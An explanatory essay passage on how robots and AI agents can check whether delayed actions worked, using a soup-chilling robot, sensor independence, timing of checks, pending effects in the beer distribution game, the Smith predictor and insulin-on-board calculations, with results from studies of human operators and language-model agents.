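| Local effect | Air temperature | Minutes | The middle of a deep pot may still be hot |
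| Final effect | Core probe | 10 minutes to first change, about two hours to a verdict | It measures one point and may slip towards the edge |

Fast signals are much better at revealing failure than at confirming success. If the start light stays dark, the robot can press the button again within seconds instead of finding out two hours later that the soup is still warm. But a lit start light rules out only one of many possible faults, so it makes sense to check the fast signals first and wait for the slow one before deciding that the action worked.

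The air temperature doesn't show whether the soup's core has cooled, though it is the most tempting substitute for the probe because it measures cold. If the soup from the earlier cooling example goes into a deeper pot that doubles its time constant to 90 minutes, the core is still at about 18 °C after two hours, but the air sensor could read 0 °C with either pot.

The core probe can also mislead. If it loses power, its screen may keep showing the last value. To guard against this, ECSS requires that onboard automation use only valid readings and that ground staff be able to tell when each status reading was taken. A final probe reading also doesn't show how the soup reached that temperature, so the cook needs the cooling record too. Similarly, in Yang and colleagues' simulated parking task, a correct final position does not make up for crossing a boundary on the way.

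### Joint data and camera images

A robot's actions can likewise be checked using readings of its own machinery or readings of the world. Song and colleagues audited checkers that read the gripper command, which is among the weakest signals. Measured joint movements are better evidence, but they still describe the arm rather than the object.

*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) tested how much joint data can reveal about false successes. A simulated two-armed robot passed a cube from one arm to the other, or inserted a peg in a socket. Small random changes to the object's position, angle and friction made some attempts fail. Bedi used a simple check on the joint data in place of a robot's own success report, and kept 500 attempts per task that passed it. Of these, 238 cube transfers and 159 peg insertions were false successes, according to the simulator's record of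 where the object ended up.

Bedi then trained one detector on joint speeds and another on the final camera image, and tested each on 150 attempts not used to train it. The image detector used only the object's horizontal position, vertical position and visible area in the image.

| Task | Evidence | False successes caught | Real successes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joint data | 97% | 98% |
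| Cube transfer | Camera | 99% | 99% |
| Peg insertion | Joint data | 65% | 81% |
| Peg insertion | Camera | 94% | 99% |

For peg insertion, these rates mean the joint detector caught 31 of 48 false successes and wrongly rejected 19 of 102 real ones. The camera detector caught 45 and wrongly rejected one. Bedi attributes the cube result to the weight the arm carries, which changes when a transfer fails and alters how the joints move. A peg can end up beside its socket without changing the joints' motion as clearly.

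Bedi warns that even the joint-data figures are too high. The simulator added no noise to the measurements, so the detector could use differences of about one part in a thousand. In the first part of the cube task, for example, the average speed measure was 0.8598 for real successes and 0.8608 for false ones. Attempts within each group varied by only about that much, because the simulated attempts were nearly identical. The noise in a real robot's sensors would hide this difference. The peg result also came from a scripted controller that had the peg's true position and steered towards it, so the arm's path carried information that another controller's might not. Bedi therefore treats 97% and 65% as upper bounds.

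Camera data also calls for some caution, because finding an object by its colour is harder on a cluttered bench with a gripper in the way than in a clean simulated picture. The study used only two tasks and one random seed, so it doesn't show how much better cameras are in general. It does give a good reason not to trust joint data alone when the effect concerns an object's position.

Sometimes a camera shows the effect less clearly than the robot's internal signals. In *META-Robot* (2026), a simulated robot had to pick up a thin, rigid sheet lying flat on a table, where images alone hardly show the point of contact. The robot lowered its gripper slowly, used internal feedback to tell whether it had touched the sheet or the table, adjusted, and checked the grasp after lifting. It succeeded in 78% of attempts with these signals and 50% without them. A signal is useful if a failure would change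 its reading, which depends on the task.

Combining sources of sensor data often helps. In *Multimodal Behaviour Trees for Robotic Laboratory Task Automation* (2025), a robot that screws caps on laboratory vials had a higher average success rate with combined data than with single types, by about 6% for placing the cap and 18% for tightening it. Yet in two of 25 trials of the complete task, the program registered success before the vial was sealed, so even combined data can evidently fail to distinguish a nearly tight cap from a tight one.

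### When two signals count as two

For critical functions, ECSS requires at least two independently obtained measurements. Two displays of the same reading don't meet that requirement. For instance, the numbers on the chiller door and the office screen may both come from one probe.

Two signals are independent, for this purpose, if a false reading from one does not make a false reading from the other more likely. Suppose the soup is warm, and each of two sensors has a 10% chance of wrongly showing that it is cold. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability

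0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01,

or 1%. Now suppose instead that 8 of those 10 percentage points come from a shared fault, such as a software error that affects both readings. Both sensors are then wrong about 8% of the time. The second sensor has cut the risk from 10% to 8%, although two matching numbers on a screen look just as convincing as before.

Two signals can also share a fault that isn't electrical. At Three Mile Island, the pipe and the drain tank had separate instruments, and both gave correct warnings. But one leaking valve had been affecting both for months, so the readings were not independent evidence, and both warnings could be dismissed as effects of the leak. A supervisor learned more by comparing two pipes, because the old leak could not easily explain the difference between them.

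When pairing signals, it helps to ask which single fault could make both look right while the effect is absent. A second probe beside the first guards against a broken sensor, but if both slip to the edge of the pot, they will read too cold. A handheld thermometer in the middle would catch either problem. Models that judge the same camera image can miss the same failures, so adding a weight or temperature reading usually helps more than adding another model. Bedi's joint detector used the same kind of data as the success check it was correcting and still found errors that the simpler check had missed, but for the peg it left about a third of them undetected.

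Independent signals also have to be evidence about the same claim. The door switch is independent of the core probe and can help explain a warm reading, but a shut door doesn't confirm that the soup is cold. When two signals about the same claim disagree, averaging them is a bad idea. If the probe reads 4 °C and a thermometer reads 16 °C, one of them is probably wrong or in the wrong place, and the cook should find out which before anyone eats the soup.

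### When no sensor shows the effect

The best remedy is usually to add a sensor. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required every plant to show the water level in its containment building continuously in the control room. A kitchen without a core probe can buy one for far less than a spoiled batch costs. The new sensor should measure the effect itself if possible, and people must be able to notice its reading. The control room at Three Mile Island had more than 750 alarms, and about 100 of them went off in the first few minutes of the accident. Malone and colleagues also found that a short operator at the front panels could not see 26% of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels.

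For an occasional job, it may be cheaper to send someone to look. That person needs to know what to measure, where, and what result would count as failure. One visit may not be enough, as with the drain tank, so the person should note the time and take a second reading later. Looking can also disturb the effect. Opening the chiller to test the soup lets in warm air, which is a reason to use a probe with a cable for frequent checks.

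Sometimes neither is possible, or getting the answer isn't worth the effort. The robot should then leave the outcome marked as unknown and note the highest rung the evidence reached. For the soup, it could record that the chiller started at six, that the air reached 0 °C by quarter past, and that nobody measured the core. Until someone does, the soup should stay off tomorrow's lunch list. If nobody kept a cooling record, the cook won't know whether the soup is safe and will have to decide whether to throw it away.

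## Deciding when to check and how long to wait

A well-chosen signal can still mislead if someone reads it at the wrong time. Five minutes after the robot presses start, the soup is still hot whether or not the chiller works. A reading after two hours is far more informative, but if the chiller has failed, the soup has been warm all that time. Choosing when to check therefore means weighing how much a reading would reveal against the harm that waiting could do.

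### How people wait for delayed results

In *Remote Manipulation with Transmission Delay* (1965), the engineer William Ferrell studied people who worked a remote mechanical hand and saw its movements up to about three seconds late. They settled on a strategy of moving and waiting. They made a short movement, stopped until they could see its result, and then made the next one. This kept the work accurate, at a price of roughly one delay per movement:

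total time ≈ time without delay + number of movements × delay

Waiting three seconds after each of ten movements adds about 30 seconds, which is acceptable for most jobs. Waiting for the soup takes two hours, and the robot has other work to do in that time, such as washing carrots.

Crossman and Cooke, in *Manual Control of Slow-Response Systems* (1962), studied a slower process, in which people had to bring a water bath to a set temperature by adjusting its heater. Beginners tended to over-correct while their earlier adjustments were still taking effect. Practised operators made few adjustments because they had learned roughly what temperature a given setting would produce and could wait for the bath to reach it.

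Deciding how long to wait therefore takes some idea of how long the response should take, and people find this hard to learn. Brehmer and Nählinder report that in earlier experiments with simulated forest fires, people coped with time constants but struggled considerably with dead time and late reports. Their own two experiments suggest that people coped only crudely even with time constants. Students acted as fire chiefs with eight crews. A nearby fire needed one crew, while a distant fire needed four because it would spread while the crews travelled.

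In the first experiment, ten students fought 28 fires each. They sent an average of 3.2 crews to nearby fires and 4.2 to distant ones. They had also moved nearly all their crews to new positions before each fire broke out, which made the exact travel times matter less. In the second experiment, 40 students had to leave their crews in place until a fire started. In their first response they did not distinguish between nearby and distant fires, but with practice they sent more crews to both, raising the average from 1.6 to 2.5. They lost their base in 84 of 800 fires, compared with 2 of 280 in the first experiment, although the experiments also differed in other ways, such as how fast the simulation ran. The best students sent more crews at once but were no better than the rest at telling nearby fires from distant ones.

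To give 46 students more help, Brehmer and Elg had them choose between sending one crew or two to 60 practice fires, with feedback after each, and then to 30 test fires without feedback. Students who had practised mostly on fires that needed two crews sent two to 92% of such fires in the test, but also to 49% of the fires that needed only one. Brehmer and Elg call this rule "better safe than sorry". It works because sending an extra crew wastes a little money, while sending one too few means failing to control the fire. Someone expecting a result can apply the same rule by waiting longer than necessary. That is sensible if the wait is harmless, but with soup in a broken chiller, waiting too long is a worse mistake than checking too early.

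Expecting false alarms also makes people wait. In *Decision making in a dynamic situation*, a study for the Dutch research organisation TNO, Kerstholt (1994) had 30 students look after a simulated runner whose fitness appeared as a line on a screen. When the line began to fall, either the runner had one of three disorders and would collapse without the right treatment, or it was a false alarm and the runner would recover unaided. The students could pay for information about symptoms, and they lost money for wrong treatments and collapses. One group knew that 25% of the falls were false alarms, another 50%, and the third 75%.

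The more false alarms a group expected, the longer it waited before asking about symptoms or treating the runner. When the disorder was real, the runner collapsed in 10% of cases in the first group, 17% in the second and 31% in the third. Some of this waiting made sense because it avoided paying for questions about runners who would have recovered anyway. But students who expected more false alarms also took longer to choose a treatment after asking and drew worse conclusions from the answers, neither of which saved them money. Kerstholt suggests they were bored and made less effort.

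The students also timed their checks badly. They tended to step in at about the same fitness level whether a runner would take 25 seconds to collapse or only 8, so they had less time to act when fitness fell faster. Collapses rose from 10% at the slowest speed to 29% at the fastest. The students would have done better to go by the time left for a remedy than by how low fitness had fallen.

### When a reading can separate success from failure

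The soup shows how to work out a good time to check. Suppose that the chiller's air is at 2 °C, the time constant is 40 minutes and there is no dead time. The core starts at 60 °C, and after t minutes its temperature is

2 + 58e^(−t/40),

which reaches 5 °C after about 118 minutes. If the robot has left the door ajar, the air settles at 8 °C instead. The core then follows 8 + 52e^(−t/40) and never gets below 8 °C. The gap between the two cases is

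6(1 − e^(−t/40)) degrees.

The gap starts at zero and approaches 6 °C. Suppose the probe's readings scatter around the true temperature with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. The simplest test is to set a threshold halfway between the two expected temperatures and blame the door if the reading is above it. The test gives the wrong answer when noise shifts the reading by more than half the gap toward the other expected temperature. If the noise is normally distributed, this happens with probability Φ(−gap/3), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and 3 is twice the standard deviation.

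| Minutes since start | Core, door shut | Core, door ajar | Gap | Chance that one reading misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53.2 °C | 53.9 °C | 0.7 °C | 41% |
| 20 | 37.2 °C | 39.5 °C | 2.4 °C | 22% |
| 60 | 14.9 °C | 19.6 °C | 4.7 °C | 6% |
| 120 | 4.9 °C | 10.6 °C | 5.7 °C | 3% |

A reading at five minutes is little better than chance. Most of the improvement comes in the first hour, and the second hour only halves an error rate that is already low.

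Averaging n independent readings reduces the noise only by a factor of √n, so the robot would need 44 readings at minute 5 to do as well as one reading at minute 60. If the probe has slipped, averaging won't remove the resulting error, because all 44 readings share it.

Interpreting the early readings also requires knowing the time constant. If tonight's pot is slightly deeper and its time constant is 50 minutes, the core is at 40.9 °C after 20 minutes with the door properly shut. That is warmer than the ordinary pot with the door ajar, so the test would probably lead to the wrong conclusion that the door was open. After four hours the two cases are easy to distinguish, because the deep pot is at 2.5 °C and the ordinary pot with the door ajar is still at 8.1 °C. By then the readings depend mainly on the temperature at which the soup settles rather than on its speed of cooling, which varies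 from pot to pot.

The share of alarms that are false also depends on how often the fault occurs. If the robot leaves the door ajar once in 20 batches, about 84% of the alarms at minute 20 will be false, because good batches far outnumber bad ones. At minute 60, 55% will still be false. False alarms are tolerable if the robot only has to glance at the door. But if every alarm calls a cook away from the stove, the cook may start responding late, as Kerstholt's students did.

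Waiting for a clearer reading can leave too little time to fix a fault. The cook's outcome statement requires the core to be below 5 °C within 120 minutes. If the robot finds the door ajar and shuts it at minute 60, the core gets below 5 °C at about minute 131, even if the air returns to 2 °C at once. To meet the deadline, the robot has to shut the door within the first 13 minutes, when a single probe reading is still misleading 29% of the time. The switch on the door solves this problem, which no schedule of single probe readings can, by showing the fault within seconds. The robot should still read the probe at minute 60 to catch faults that the switch misses, and at minute 120 to check whether the core is below 5 °C.

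### What silence means

Often the robot has received no reading, and how it should interpret that depends on which outcome would have produced a message.

Suppose that 90% of actions work, and that a working action sends a message after 30 minutes on average. The delay is exponential, which means that a message that hasn't come yet is equally likely to come in any given minute from now on. Failed actions send nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action worked after t minutes of silence is

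0.9e^(−t/30) / (0.9e^(−t/30) + 0.1).

Out of 1,000 actions, 900 work, and after an hour about 122 of those have still sent no message. All 100 failures are silent as well, so about 122 of the 222 silent actions, or 55%, are successes.

Now suppose that only failures send a message, like a chiller with an alarm, and that the delay is the same. After an hour about 14 of the 100 failures are still silent, along with all 900 successes. The probability of success is then

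0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1e^(−t/30)),

or 98.5%.

| Silence so far | Only successes send a message | Only failures send a message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| 30 minutes | 77% | 96% |
| 60 minutes | 55% | 98.5% |
| 120 minutes | 14% | 99.8% |

If neither success nor failure triggers a message, as with hidden feedback, the probability stays at 90% however long the robot waits. Silence also leaves the probability unchanged if both trigger messages with the same delay.

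The right-hand column holds only if the alarm always works. If a fifth of failures never set it off, perhaps because of a flat battery, silence cannot raise the probability of success above 97.8%, even after a whole night. The problem is worse if the alarm shares a power supply with the chiller, because a power cut would stop both. A chiller that sends a routine message every ten minutes avoids this problem, because a missing message is a reason to check.

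The exponential delay simplifies the arithmetic, but it doesn't fit the way soup cools. If a probe sends a message when the core passes 5 °C, the messages from working chillers will cluster around minute 118. Suppose their standard deviation is five minutes. If no message has arrived by minute 110, the probability of success is almost unchanged, at 89%. If none has arrived by minute 130, it has dropped to 7%. Nearly all the information comes in those 20 minutes, so a robot that lowers its estimate steadily from the start lowers it too early.

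### Language models and elapsed time

To use any of this, a robot's controller needs the usual duration of a process and the time elapsed so far. A language model can learn usual durations from the recipes and manuals in its training text. But it can't work out the elapsed time from the text it is generating, because that text doesn't show how fast time is passing.

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models how long they would take on each of 68 tasks, such as debugging code or writing a summary, and then timed them. The typical estimate was 6.1 times the true duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Two smaller open models tended to guess too low, and their estimates had no significant relation to the actual times. The models also couldn't reliably tell how long a finished task had taken. After some jobs with several steps and tools, GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds when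 ten minutes had passed. Newer models may guess better, but they don't need to guess, because the robot's software can record the time when the pot goes in and subtract it from the current time.

A model that has access to the time won't necessarily use it. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recheck old information when they should. They wrote 1,864 conversations in which a model had already looked something up, such as a share price or a regulation, and the user then asked a question that depended on it. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the question. People judged whether the model should look again or answer from what it had, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which the judges clearly agreed.

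Each of 18 models received a score that averaged how often it looked again when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they did not. Guessing gives 50%. The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message. Models looked things up more often in longer conversations, which suggests they were using the number of messages as a rough substitute for elapsed time. The Qwen3 models' written reasoning contained a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

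A general reminder to keep track of time made almost no difference. Detailed rules with examples considerably helped some reasoning models, such as o3. Further training on the human judgments greatly improved the small models the researchers tried it on. So the weakness can probably be fixed, but a kitchen that can't retrain its robot's model would do better to make the rule explicit. For example, the software could discard any temperature reading more than 20 minutes old, so that the model has to request a new one.

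### Agents that choose their own waiting time

*Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models direct practice at waiting in a simulation of Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many computers. After one of three commands, the model could sleep for as many seconds as it chose or check whether the job had finished. The jobs took 35, 45 and 55 seconds on average, with random variation. Before each attempt, the model saw how long it had slept and how many checks it had needed on earlier attempts.

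She and colleagues measured performance with a regret score, for which lower is better:

regret = N · e^((T_confirm − T_true) / T_true)

N is the number of checks, T_true is how long the job took, and T_confirm is when the model confirmed it was done. A single check at the moment the job finishes scores 1. For a 40-second job, confirming completion 20 seconds late with one check scores about 1.65, while confirming it on time with two checks scores 2.

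Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with long waits and shortened them over 12 attempts. GPT-5.1 was close to the right wait from the start. Qwen3-Next always waited 60 seconds. It scored competitively without learning how long the jobs took, because 60 seconds happened to be enough for all three. The same fixed wait would lead to repeated useless checks on a ten-minute job and waste nearly a minute on a five-second one. A good score for waiting is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge durations, unless the durations in the test vary widely.

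The gradual shortening is also less impressive than it looks, because the instructions told the models to start with a long wait and then cut it by 10 to 20%. In a longer run, another model, Kimi K2, first waited 60 seconds for the slowest job, 90 for the middle one and 120 for the fastest, which is the wrong way round. It then cut its wait for the middle job in stages from 90 seconds to 45, concluded from this that the system had become more efficient, and planned to wait 40 seconds next. The job still took 45 seconds on average. The record contained only the model's own waits, and a successful check after 60 seconds shows only that the job took no more than 60 seconds. Recording actual finishing times, where a device can supply them, would prevent this mistake.

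The regret score would be a poor guide for a kitchen. A second check doubles the score, and so does confirming the result late by 69% of the job's duration. For soup that takes 118 minutes, one extra look at a thermometer therefore counts as much as finding out 82 minutes late. That may suit a model if each check uses resources and a delay does no harm. The soup needs a score with a much smaller penalty for checking and a larger one for finding a failure late.

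### Actions scheduled for later

Waiting is even harder when the action must happen later. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 600 requests in a simulated home where devices gradually change the temperature, humidity, light and air quality. GPT-5.1 succeeded on 86% of feasible requests to set a device directly, but only 60%, 72% and 56% on three kinds of feasible scheduling request, such as turning off the kitchen lights when the dishwasher finishes.

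The researchers attribute part of the difference to feedback. If a model sends a device an invalid command, it gets an error message and can try again. More than 40% of the successful direct requests they analysed included such a recovery. The scheduler's reply is the weakest form of confirmation, because it shows only that the plan has been stored. If a command fails at its scheduled time, the model receives no error.

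More frequent checking helped little. Seo and colleagues took 85 scheduling requests on which GPT-4.1 had failed and prompted it every five minutes to review its plans and the state of the home, including once after the scheduled action. It corrected 7 of the 85. When a simulated user told it that the device wasn't in the expected state, it corrected 52. The researchers rightly call this an upper limit, because the simulated user already had the right answer. These repairs also came after the scheduled time. Still, GPT-4.1 evidently could fix many of its mistakes once it was told about them. The periodic reviews helped less because the model had to notice the mistakes itself. Software that compares each reading with a written outcome statement could detect some of them for it.

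Checks can also come too early. On requests that only hinted at what the user wanted, GPT-4.1 often set lights to change brightness over two or three seconds, but the simulator judged the result immediately. Waiting three more seconds let these changes finish and raised the success rate on these requests from 44% to 62%. The users hadn't asked for a gradual change, so the original failing verdicts were defensible if the test was of following instructions, but they were wrong about whether the room would get brighter.

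Newer models still struggle with timing. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of a model and the software that runs its tools, using an adapted version of SimuHome among other tasks. Fifteen of the home tasks had timing criteria. Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Opus 5 did best, meeting all the timing criteria on 10 of these tasks. OpenAI's Codex met them on 8, both with GPT-6 Astra and with GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference of two tasks is too small to rank the systems. All three scored above 92% on the home tasks overall, because the overall score gives partial credit and timing is only one part of it. An overseer therefore couldn't tell from that score alone how often the timing went wrong.

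In many of the failures, the system had submitted a schedule, but the device wasn't in the required state at the next checkpoint or the room hadn't reached its target by the deadline. In a related failure, during a task with simulated building bricks, GPT-6 noticed that a structure had drifted by about 4 mm and corrected for it. The drift continued, so GPT-6 needed to keep checking the position, but it went on using its old estimate.

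### Polling, blocking and predicted waiting

Polling means checking at short, regular intervals. Blocking means doing nothing else until the result arrives. In predicted waiting, the agent estimates how long the process will take and checks at about that time. She et al. favour predicted waiting, but their experiment compared models and did not test polling or blocking.

Their main objection to polling is that repeated results fill up the text a language model has to read, which can make its reasoning worse. This is a good reason not to have the model read a thermometer 120 times, but polling doesn't require that. A few lines of ordinary code can read the probe every minute and call the model only when something needs a decision.

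Polling a noisy sensor until one reading passes can also produce a false success. Suppose the door is ajar and the soup has settled at 8 °C. With the 1.5 °C noise from before, a single reading has a 2.3% chance of being below 5 °C. But if the program reads the probe every minute and stops at the first reading below 5 °C, it has about a 75% chance of wrongly declaring the soup cold within an hour. The 30-minute hold in the cook's outcome statement prevents this, but if every reading had to pass, the program would also reject good soup, because a core at 4 °C would give a reading above 5 °C about a quarter of the time. The program should instead compare the average of several readings with the limit.

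Blocking is the simplest method to get right, and it suits short delays. A robot that has just let go of a cup can stand still for a second to see whether it falls. Blocking is also the safest choice when the next action would be dangerous if the last one had failed. But a robot that blocks for two hours can't do other work in that time, such as washing carrots. If the effect never comes, the robot will wait indefinitely, so every blocking wait needs a time limit and a plan for what to do when it expires. The robot should also end the wait by measuring the effect itself, rather than relying on the chiller's "cycle complete" message.

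The best evidence for letting an agent choose how long to observe comes from a medical task in Dai and colleagues' benchmark. A model diagnosed patients from recorded vital signs and could ask for more hours of data. When GPT-5.6 Sol chose for itself, it used 6.4 hours on average and its first diagnosis was right in 56.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% when it had a fixed window of nine hours. The gain in accuracy is too small to mean much, but the model did at least as well with less data. Longer observation wasn't reliably better across systems either. Opus 5 reached 73.3% with about 35 hours of data in one set-up and 55.6% with 48 hours in another.

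Predicted waiting has a weakness that these averages don't show. If the agent checks only once, at the expected finishing time, that timing is good if the action worked, but the agent won't notice a failure in the first minute until then. The agent should therefore use the forecast only to time the final check for success, and should also check for failure earlier.

The robot can combine all three methods. It blocks for the few seconds it takes to see that the door switch has closed and the compressor is drawing current, and then goes to wash the carrots. A small program monitors the switch and averages the probe's readings. It calls the robot back at once if the door opens, or at minute 60 if the soup's core is above about 17 °C, which is halfway between the temperatures expected with the door shut and with it ajar. At minute 120 it sends a message whether or not the soup has reached 5 °C.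 If no message has come by minute 125, the program has probably failed, and the robot should fetch a thermometer.

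## Acting again before the first effect has appeared

An agent that sees no result may act again before its first action has had time to show an effect. Suppose a robot has to neutralise a tank of alkaline water, which takes 100 ml of acid. The acid must mix and drift to a sensor at the far end, so a dose takes 10 minutes to show. The robot checks the sensor every 2 minutes and adds 100 ml whenever the reading hasn't changed. It doses at minutes 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. At minute 10 the first dose registers and the robot stops, but by then it has added 500 ml. The reading gets steadily worse until minute 18 as the other four doses reach the sensor.

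The sensor was working throughout. The robot went wrong by comparing the reading with the target and leaving out the doses on their way. These are pending effects, which an action has already set in motion but which nobody can see yet. The remedy is a subtraction:

next dose = amount required − amount registered − amount pending

At minute 2 this gives 100 − 0 − 100 = 0, so the robot waits. At minute 10 the dose moves from "pending" to "registered", and the answer is still 0.

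Without the subtraction, adding alkali to correct the surplus wouldn't help much. The alkali also takes 10 minutes to show, so the robot would add too much of it too.

### The beer distribution game

People make the same mistake in a classroom exercise from MIT called the beer distribution game. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they ship beer to the business below them and order more from the one above. Beer arrives about four weeks after it is ordered, or later if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week and each case owed to a customer costs $1. Consumers buy 4 cases a week at first and 8 from week 5, but only the retailer sees this.

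Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987; journal version 1989) analysed 11 games with 44 players, including students and senior executives. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Orders rose far too high and then collapsed, and the swings grew along the chain. Factory orders peaked at 32 cases a week on average, although consumers never bought more than 8.

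Sterman fitted each player's orders to a formula:

order = expected demand + α · (target − stock − β · pending)

Here α is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week, and β is the share of pending orders the player takes into account. β ranges from 0, for a player who ignores orders until they arrive, to 1, for a player who counts every case on its way. The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of their pending orders. A dosing robot that counted 34% of its pending acid would add 100 ml, then 66, 44, 29 and 19, or about 257 ml before the first dose registered.

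The player at one factory ignored pending orders (β = 0) and tried to close 65% of the gap each week. That factory's orders climbed to 50 cases a week, and it ended up with 69 cases in stock and hardly any demand for them. The player at another factory counted all the pending orders. The distributor it supplied ordered even more wildly, but the factory's own orders swung less than the distributor's.

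After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what consumers had bought. Most drew a large rise followed by a fall, and blamed the consumers for their losses. Few suspected their own orders. An overseer who watches the acid reading get worse from minute 10 to minute 18 could likewise look for a leak.

Sterman discarded 37 of 48 games because of errors in the players' handwritten records. The discarded games tended to have somewhat wilder swings, so the average player was probably a little worse than these results suggest.

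### The cold-store task

In the 1980s Reichert and Dörner devised a task for one person, so other players' orders don't complicate it. The participant manages a supermarket whose cold store has lost its automatic control, and must use a hand regulator to bring the temperature to 4 °C. The numbers on the regulator don't match those on the thermometer, and the temperature responds late. About 20% of the original participants coped with the task. In *Cultural differences in dynamic decision-making strategies in a non-linear, time-delayed task*, Güss and Dörner (2011) predicted a similar share for participants in five countries, and their results confirmed it.

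*Dynamic decision-making of airline pilots in low-fidelity simulation* (2020) reports the same task with 478 airline pilots. Each had eight minutes, and 61% failed to finish within 0.4 °C of the target. Four judges sorted the pilots by strategy. "Adaptors" changed the setting, waited for the response and then adjusted gradually, and 116 of the 143 reached the target. "Cautious" pilots made small changes almost continuously, and only 19 of 169 succeeded. A third group switched strategy partway through, and a fourth swung the regulator between its extremes. The judges couldn't agree on the remaining 97 pilots.

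The comparison exaggerates the benefit of waiting, because the judges worked from graphs that also showed the temperature. A pilot whose temperature settled near 4 °C would have looked more like an adaptor. Still, the cautious group's results are a useful warning that even small corrections, if they come faster than the system responds, add up before anyone can see what the first one did.

### Does it help to display pending effects?

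The beer game offers indirect evidence on whether a robot's designers could solve the problem by putting the pending doses on a screen. *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2006) describes a version played by 44 students, in which everyone knew that consumer demand would be anywhere from 0 to 8 cases, with equal probability. All 44 gave their pending orders less weight than their stock, on average about an eighth as much. An informal session with 20 logistics professionals gave similar results.

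Another 44 students played with a chart of all four businesses' stock on the screen. Orders varied less, especially at the distributor and the factory, which could now see shortages developing further down the supply chain. But 42 of the 44 still gave too little weight to their pending orders. The chart showed stock and unfilled customer orders, but not the beer each player had on the way, so this experiment didn't directly test the remedy.

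Language models react to the same kind of chart much as people do. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) had models from DeepSeek and OpenAI play all four roles. Order swings grew along the chain in every set-up, and sharing stock levels reduced them. For teams of only GPT-5 models, the average variance of orders fell from 31.4 to 13.7.

A more recent experiment put the pending orders themselves in front of the models. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, added a port that might close in a storm. Every day, each agent's prompt stated how much it had ordered and not yet received. The researchers then estimated how much weight the agents gave this number compared with their stock:

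| Decision maker | Share of pending orders counted |
|---|---|
| Sterman's players | 34% on average |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69% to 90%, depending on the role |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% to 84% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 47% to 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27% as importer, 13% as wholesaler |

As retailer and factory, Sonnet ordered more when earlier orders were still on the way. Its importer also increased its orders while the port was closed, although nothing could get through until the port reopened. Every prompt included the pending orders, so the experiment shows that a model can be given the right number and still use it poorly. It can't show how much including the number helped, because no prompt left it out. The models ran with little reasoning and a single prompt wording, so other settings might give better results.

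Joo and colleagues suggest giving agents the precomputed total of stock minus backlog plus pending orders. Their benchmark gives a reason to go further and let ordinary software place the order. In normal weather, a fixed rule that ordered enough each day to bring this total back to a target beat all four models, whose costs were 4% to 77% higher. The rule had an advantage because the researchers had tuned it to this pattern of demand, but engineers can usually do the same for a dosing robot.

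### The Smith predictor

Subtracting pending doses works well if each dose takes effect all at once. Many effects build up gradually, and other things may disturb the tank in the meantime. In 1957 the American engineer Otto Smith proposed a controller that deals with both. It uses a model of the process and goes through four steps each time it acts:

1. Calculate what the sensor would read now if there were no dead time. After the first dose of acid, this is 100 ml.
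2. Look up the same calculation from 10 minutes ago. This is what the sensor should be showing now.
3. Subtract this delayed prediction from the actual reading. Any difference comes from a disturbance or an error in the model.
4. Add the difference to the result of step 1, and choose the next dose from the total.

At minute 2, the first calculation gives 100 ml, and the delayed prediction and the sensor reading are both 0. They match, so the total needs no correction and the robot adds nothing. Suppose alkali has leaked into the tank and used up 20 ml of acid. At minute 10, the sensor reads 80 ml, but the model predicted 100. The total falls to 80 ml, and the robot adds the missing 20 ml. At minute 12, it counts this new dose as pending and doesn't add it again.

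The method depends on knowing the dead time. If the acid really takes 14 minutes and the model assumes 10, this happens (all amounts in ml):

| Minute | Without dead time | Delayed prediction | Sensor | Corrected total | Next dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 to 8 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 12 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 14 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 |

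At minute 10 the controller treats the late dose as lost and adds another. The tank ends up with twice the acid it needs, which is still much better than adding 500 ml. The simple subtraction fails in the same way if the robot removes a dose from the pending total after 10 minutes.

If the real delay is shorter than the model assumes, the dose takes effect sooner than predicted and the controller treats it as unexpected extra acid. That does no harm if the robot can only add acid, but a robot that can also add alkali would cancel a correct dose.

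When the delay varies, it is safer for the robot to wait for the longest plausible delay before treating a dose as lost. The robot should also record how long each dose takes to have an effect, because an old estimate will be wrong if the pump wears or someone fills the tank higher than usual.

### Insulin on board

Andresen and Schmid, in *Transfer beim Umgang mit einem einfachen dynamischen System*, compare the cold store to controlling blood sugar with insulin, where the same mistake can be dangerous. Injected insulin keeps lowering blood sugar for several hours. A person who takes a dose after a high reading and gets another high reading an hour later may take a second full dose, and the two together can cause unconsciousness or death.

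Automated insulin delivery systems, which combine a glucose sensor, a pump and a program that sets the doses, guard against this by keeping track of "insulin on board". This is the part of earlier doses that has yet to act. A simplified calculation goes as follows:

1. The reading is 14 mmol/L, the target is 6, and one unit of insulin lowers the reading by 2. The system gives 4 units.
2. An hour later the reading is 13. Closing the gap of 7 would take 3.5 units.
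3. The program assumes that a dose acts evenly over four hours, so three-quarters of the first dose, or 3 units, is still to come.
4. It subtracts these and gives 0.5 units.

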